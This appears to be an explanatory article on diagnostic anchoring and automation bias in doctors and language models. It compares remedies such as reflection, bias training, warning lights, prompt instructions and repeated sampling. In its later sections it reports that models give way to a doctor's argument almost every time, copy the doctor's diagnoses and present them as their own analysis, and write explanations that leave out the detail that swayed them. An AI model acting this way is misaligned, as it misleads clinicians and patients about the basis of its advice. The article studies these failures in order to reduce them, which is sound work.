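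Doctors who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, they were 94% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw its findings from the start. When the AI was wrong, they were 66% accurate, compared with 62%. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 90% and 91%. Those who recorded their findings first later changed only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, which protected them from its mistakes but also meant they ignored much of its good advice.

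The specialists in the PULSE study behaved differently. After committing to a diagnosis, they often revised it, and they ended with only one of the doctor and the model being right in just 6% to 15% of cases. For another six doctors, who saw the model's output together with the case, the figure was 12% to 37%. The doctors who diagnosed first therefore ended up closer to the model, but the two groups were different people with different levels of experience, so the order may not be the cause. The task probably matters too. Junior doctors facing very rare diseases had good reason to doubt their first answers, while the veterinary radiologists were experts reading familiar images, and the AI gave them a probability without an argument.

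A doctor and a model can form independent opinions and still end in agreement. The specialists in the PULSE study wrote down their diagnoses before seeing the model's, and the model worked only from the case. Comparing these first answers would have shown whether they agreed independently, even if the final answers converged. In the doctor-first version of Everett's trial, only the doctor's first answer was independent.

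Whether a doctor gives the model her own diagnosis matters most when the model agrees with her. Suppose she gives a heart attack a probability of 80% and four other conditions 5% each. She gives the model only the patient's findings, and it is right 85% of the time, with errors that are independent of hers and spread evenly across the wrong diagnoses. If it also says heart attack, her confidence should rise to 99%. If she instead argues for a heart attack, and the model behaves as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, it ends up agreeing with her every time she is right and 97% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement should then raise her confidence only to about 80.5%.

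## What reduces these biases in doctors and in models?

A doctor can keep her own diagnosis from influencing the model's by leaving it out of the first prompt, which has almost no drawbacks. Most other remedies take time or computing power, and some lead doctors or models to reject good advice along with bad. Researchers have measured the benefits of these remedies far more often than the drawbacks.

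### Going back over a diagnosis

If doctors settle on a diagnosis too early, making them re-examine it should help. The best-known way to do this is deliberate reflection, which *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out step by step. The doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect to see but does not. She then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each. In the chest-pain case, she would have to list the low pressure in the left arm as a finding against a heart attack, which makes it harder to blame the reading on the cuff.

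Mamede and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 36 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first assessed the diagnoses in six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like the earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they reviewed those four using structured reflection. The table gives their average scores out of 4.

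| Residents | Other cases, quickly | Look-alike cases, quickly | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The earlier cases seem to have misled the second-year residents, and reflection helped them recover about three quarters of the accuracy they had lost. But the first-year residents, who showed no such bias, also improved. The residents always reflected on a case the second time they saw it, so part of the gain may come from seeing the case twice. The study had no group that looked again without following the reflection steps, so it can't show how much the steps add.

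Reflection also takes time. In an editorial, the physicians Pauker and Wong pointed out that the experiment had not considered this, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010). They argued that doctors have time to reflect only on selected cases, and that nobody had shown how to select them. This is a serious problem because a doctor who has anchored on a diagnosis may see no reason to reconsider it.

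Two reviews ranked deliberate reflection among the most effective ways of improving diagnosis. Lambe led one of them, but a later study by Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found no benefit from either a short or a long version in 186 students. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes another experiment, in which deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases and medical students less accurate. The benefit of reflection may depend on what the doctor already knows, because listing the findings against a diagnosis helps only if she recognises them as evidence against it.

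### Teaching doctors about bias

Another approach is to teach doctors about the biases in the hope that they will catch themselves. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases, with practice cases. One was availability bias, and the other was the habit of ending a search once something turns up, as when a doctor finds a broken hand bone on an X-ray and misses a dislocated finger on the same image. Another 46 students spent the time studying on their own. Both groups took a test more than three weeks later.

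In cases with a second problem, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for it. In cases with only one problem, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second that did not exist. In both groups, 45% found the uncommon diagnosis in the cases designed to trigger availability bias. None of the differences was statistically significant. The students were generally willing to keep searching, since they reported nonexistent second problems at least as readily as they looked for real ones. But they could not tell which cases had a second problem, and a warning about stopping too soon does not teach them how.

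The researchers assigned whole teaching rotations to the seminar instead of randomising students, and the control group was small. They could have missed a benefit well below 20 percentage points. Sherbino and colleagues also suggest that novices may already reason slowly and consciously, in which case a method for slowing down intuition would help them little.

Checklists are meant to prompt doctors at the moment of decision, so they don't have to recall earlier training. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW. Its letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. The question about the opposite is aimed at anchoring. The researchers randomly assigned participants to solve ten online cases with or without the checklist,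 and those who had it had to complete it after every case.

Participants with the checklist averaged 2.8 correct answers, and those without it averaged 3.1. The confidence interval allows for a gain of about half a case at most. People took about 25 minutes with the checklist and 23 without it, a difference that could be chance. Some may have clicked through the boxes without thinking. About three quarters of the people who started did not give usable answers, leaving only 76 participants, so the trial is weak evidence for or against the checklist.

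O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 students and doctors as they worked through the cases. Most used the checklist and liked it, and some made safer plans after considering the opposite of their first idea, even when their diagnosis stayed wrong. Scoring only the diagnosis would miss that benefit. But people's liking for the checklist is weak evidence that it improves accuracy, since the trial did not find that it did.

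*The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge of diseases has small but consistent benefits. Norman co-authored the seminar trial and has long argued that ignorance causes most errors, so he is not a neutral judge. O'Sullivan and Schofield cite a more favourable review, in which most methods of reducing bias worked at least in part, though only 13 of its studies involved health professionals. Norman's conclusion fits the finding that residents who knew which features distinguish similar diseases were harder to mislead.

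### Training juniors to challenge a senior

A resident who knows that the consultant is wrong needs to know how to say so. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and colleagues (2017) taught one group of anaesthesia residents specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision and gave another group general training in teamwork. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. Since both groups were trained, the benefit seems to come from practising the challenge itself rather than from extra attention to teamwork.

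A later trial, *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, was less encouraging. It followed respiratory therapy students at two colleges in Alberta. All of them learned a three-step formula for objecting: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue". Half were also assigned an online simulation in which they had to use the formula to change a doctor's mind. About two weeks later, each student met an anaesthetist who would not stop a failing attempt to insert a breathing tube. Students succeeded if they challenged him directly three times.

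Of the 23 students who had used the online simulation, 18 (78%) succeeded, compared with 19 of the 27 who had not (70%). This gap could easily be due to chance, though a trial of 50 people could also miss a real benefit of that size. The difference between the two colleges was much larger, with 19 of 20 students (95%) succeeding at one and 18 of 30 (60%) at the other.

The researchers asked the staff why the results differed. The more successful college had an instructor who practised speaking up with students from the start of the course, and the other had nobody in that role. This explanation is plausible, since deference to doctors builds up over years. But the researchers looked for it after seeing the results, and the colleges may differ in many other ways. If this explanation is right, an effective remedy requires an instructor to practise with students from the start, which is expensive.

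About six months later, 34 of the students met a doctor who broke the rules of sterility while inserting a line into an artery. He eventually took the line out of a rubbish bin and used it again. Only 19 students stopped him, at the same rate in both groups. In the recordings, some of the others, who were busy checking the ventilator, seemed to look straight at what he was doing but could not remember it afterwards. Almost all of them knew the rule once somebody described the breach, so their silence had little to do with rank.

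The senior was wrong in every scenario, so none of these trials could show whether training also makes juniors challenge seniors who are right, which would waste time in an emergency.

### Warning doctors about a model's mistakes

In the earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians who could consult flawed advice from ChatGPT did worse than those offered sound advice, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a warning placed beside the advice. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. These physicians had also trained in using AI, for at least ten hours according to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder.

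Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half were first told how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, a deliberate use of anchoring to set their expectations. With each recommendation, they also saw a green, amber or red light and a score, which was the average rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

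If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. Some of it may have come from the sound cases, where a green light could have persuaded a sceptical doctor to accept good advice. The physicians received the light and the general accuracy figure together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The light is probably more useful because it applies to a particular recommendation, whereas a general accuracy figure doesn't show which advice to doubt.

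The errors in this trial may have been unusually easy for other models to catch, because researchers had planted them and the three independent models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, models with similar training data may make them too and give the wrong advice a green light. A doctor who has learned to trust the light would then be worse off. Each recommendation also needs three extra assessments, which cost little compared with a doctor's time but add delay.

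### Warning the model

Developers and hospitals can also put warnings in the model's prompt. Dietrich's team tried two on the radiology questions that came with misleading statements. In one, a "bias audit", they told the model to identify and disregard potentially misleading cues before answering. In the other, they gave it an example of a misleading prompt that had led to a wrong answer and asked it to avoid the same mistake. According to RSNA, the audit raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions, while the example raised it by 4.0 and 24.9.

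Neither the audit nor the example restored the models' original accuracy. If these gains apply to the average score across the three kinds of misleading prompt, the audit raised accuracy on image questions from about 17% to 32%, and the example raised it to 41%, compared with 59.5% without a misleading prompt. A model that ruled out the suggested answer and guessed among the other three would score 33%, so the audit may have led models to distrust the hint without helping them read the image. Distrusting the hint was always right in this test because every hint was misleading, but the same instruction might make a model discard a radiologist's correct observation.

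Nadkarni and Omar tested a more specific instruction, telling models to prioritize common causes and to treat vivid details, such as travel, occupation or family history, as "non-decisive unless they materially change the probability". In a third version of the prompt, they instead asked for a cautious clinician who gives such details substantial weight to avoid missing rare or serious diseases. The table shows the effect on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across all 100 cases.

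| Instruction | Chose the tempting diagnosis, without and with the cue | Chose the correct diagnosis, without and with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.6%, 50.7% | 65.2%, 44.7% |
| Give priority to common causes | 15.9%, 25.6% | 72.8%, 68.5% |
| Do not miss rare or serious diseases | 42.2%, 73.5% | 42.7%, 23.5% |

One paragraph of instructions halved how often the models chose the tempting diagnosis and took almost no extra computing. But the instructions named the kinds of detail that the researchers had used as cues. The tempting diagnosis is also never right in these cases, so a model that ignored travel altogether would not have scored any worse.

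Some real patients do have the rare disease. In the invented figures for young men back from Nigeria with a fever, 150 of 1,000 have malaria and 600 have an ordinary respiratory infection. If their written cases are identical, a model cannot tell the two groups apart and will name malaria at the same rate in both. At the rates in the table, it would name malaria in 76 of the 150 men who have it under the neutral prompt, but in only 38 when instructed to favour common causes. Among the 600 with a respiratory infection, the instruction would reduce mistaken diagnoses of malaria from 304 to 154.

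The instruction would thus prevent about four false alarms for each additional malaria case it made the model miss. That is a bad trade, because malaria can kill within days and a false alarm leads to a blood test. The same trade might be good for a rare disease that progresses slowly and needs an invasive test. A better prompt would probably ask for the most likely diagnosis and, separately, for the diagnoses the doctor must rule out. Nadkarni and Omar's three prompts all asked for a single answer.

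Warnings worked less well in conversation. Zuo and colleagues tried three on older models talking to patients who held a fixed but wrong idea of their illness, and the gains were small and inconsistent. Making the models' answers less random did not reliably help either. For most models, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points when the model only talked to the patient and OpenAI's o1-mini made the diagnosis from the transcript.

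Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to separating the conversation from the diagnosis. However, the models in the comparison group also diagnosed from the complete record, so the main change was the switch to o1-mini, a model built for reasoning. Weaker models recovered the most, as one would expect if o1-mini was simply better at diagnosis. Giving the record to a fresh copy of the model that held the conversation would test whether separation itself helps.

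### Telling the model that the doctor is unsure

A model may follow a doctor too closely because the doctor's notes sound certain. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's list. They also tried telling the model that its user was an inexperienced clinician, and combining the two. They tested these prompts on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

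When a doctor's list left out the right diagnosis, GPT-5 included that diagnosis in 65.1% of its answers, compared with 75.5% when it worked alone. All three prompts closed this gap, as well as Gemini's smaller gap of about three percentage points. With the sentence about uncertainty, Claude included the right diagnosis slightly more often after seeing the faulty list (73.0%) than it had alone (70.5%). None of the prompts removed the benefit of an expert's list. The prompts had less effect on whether the top-ranked diagnosis was right, and only Claude clearly improved on that measure.

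The prompts also made models less likely to repeat the doctor's harmful recommendations. On average, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share of potentially fatal steps that appeared at least once in 20 runs fell less, from 29.6% to 23.5%. One of the three prompts raised that share for GPT-5, from 40.7% to 51.9%, but there were only 27 potentially fatal steps, so the rise amounts to three steps.

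This remedy takes almost no effort, but someone has to add the sentence saying that the doctor is unsure. A doctor who has anchored on a diagnosis is unlikely to describe herself that way. Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask doctors to flag their uncertainty and pass it to the model. If the software instead added the sentence to every prompt, the sentence would no longer carry any information about the particular doctor. It might still reduce the model's tendency to copy, but it would misreport what a confident doctor thinks. Lopez and colleagues tested the prompts on a doctor's first list but not on the arguments that came later, when models such as GPT-4o gave way almost every time.

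### Asking the same question twenty times

Models did not repeat a doctor's bad advice every time, so Lopez and colleagues built a filter that keeps a recommendation only if it appears in more than half of 20 separate answers to the same prompt. The table shows the average share of the doctor's harmful steps that the 21 model configurations repeated.

| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half |
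|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The filter removed every potentially fatal step for 10 of the 21 configurations. It worked far less well for the models that copied most consistently. Llama 3.3 70B still repeated a third of those steps, and GPT-4o repeated nearly as many.

A doctor normally sees one answer rather than 20, so the filter helps her less than the left-hand column suggests. A filter can also make things worse. If a model repeats a dangerous step in 70% of its answers, a doctor who reads a single answer has a 30% chance of not seeing it, but a majority filter over 20 answers will almost certainly include it.

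The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that an expert had recommended, and kept 73.1%. Lopez and colleagues consider this a good trade, but that depends on which steps are lost, because an unusual test that only a minority of answers mention may be the one that reveals a rare disease. A system could reduce the loss by showing minority recommendations separately and labeling them, but the doctor would then have to judge them herself again. Generating twenty answers also costs about twenty times as much as generating one.

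### More reasoning before the answer

Users can choose how long many models reason, and more reasoning often makes the models harder to mislead. A list that omitted the right diagnosis lowered Qwen3 80B's score by 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 points with it. GPT-5 showed a similar improvement, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. In Dietrich's experiment, the misleading prompts disproportionately hurt the performance of models without reasoning when the question included an image.

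GPT-5 put the right diagnosis first 43.9% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting and 58.0% at the low one. The rate levelled off at higher settings, so a hospital might gain little from paying for more than the low one. But reasoning also made the model much less likely to accept a doctor's correct argument. Lopez and colleagues recommend using such a model as a separate second opinion rather than arguing with it. For models that agree with everything, they recommend getting the model's own list of diagnoses before revealing the doctor's.

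They expect changing how developers train models to work better than these methods, which all leave the underlying tendency in place. But training can run into the same problem as reasoning, as Xiao and colleagues found when they trained a model to hold firm.

### Does an explanation reveal the influence?

A doctor could discount a swayed answer if the model's explanation showed what had swayed it. Nadkarni and Omar ran a word search on models' explanations for cases with a tempting detail. Of the explanations written under the neutral instruction, 59.4% mentioned the detail and 39.8% used it to justify the tempting diagnosis, although models chose that diagnosis in more than half of the cases with such a detail. Some explanations may therefore have left out the detail that swayed the answer. However, a word search can miss a paraphrase, and the figures do not link each explanation to its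 answer.

The wording of the explanations also changed with the instructions. When instructed to give priority to common causes, models discussed how common diseases are in 52.6% of explanations, up from 29.4%. When instructed not to miss serious diseases, they mentioned risk in 31.4%, up from 2.6%. The models' choices changed too, so the new wording may reflect a change in how they weighed the evidence. But they may also have borrowed the prompt's vocabulary, and a reader could not tell which from the explanations.

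A doctor's influence on a model can be even harder to detect. Lopez and colleagues point out that a doctor can see and allow for open agreement, but in their experiments the models copied items from the doctor's list and presented them as their own analysis. They could detect the copying only because they had also run each case without the list.

Even an accurate explanation may not help the reader much. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment led by Jabbour in which explanations were meant to help 457 clinicians spot a model's faulty reasoning. The explanations made little difference, but the model read X-rays and its explanations were not in prose.

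The form of a language model's explanation seems to affect doctors' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press report, describes an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a differential diagnosis instead, they were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may give a radiologist more to check against the image than a list of plausible diseases does. The steps can help even if they do not describe how the model reached its answer, because the doctor is checking the argument itself.

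The more direct way to find out whether an opinion swayed a model is to ask again without it. Hospital software could send each case several times with the doctor's opinion and several times without, then show her where the lists of diagnoses differ. This would multiply the computing needed. It would also miss any influence from the case description itself, if she had recorded the patient's findings in a way that favoured her diagnosis.
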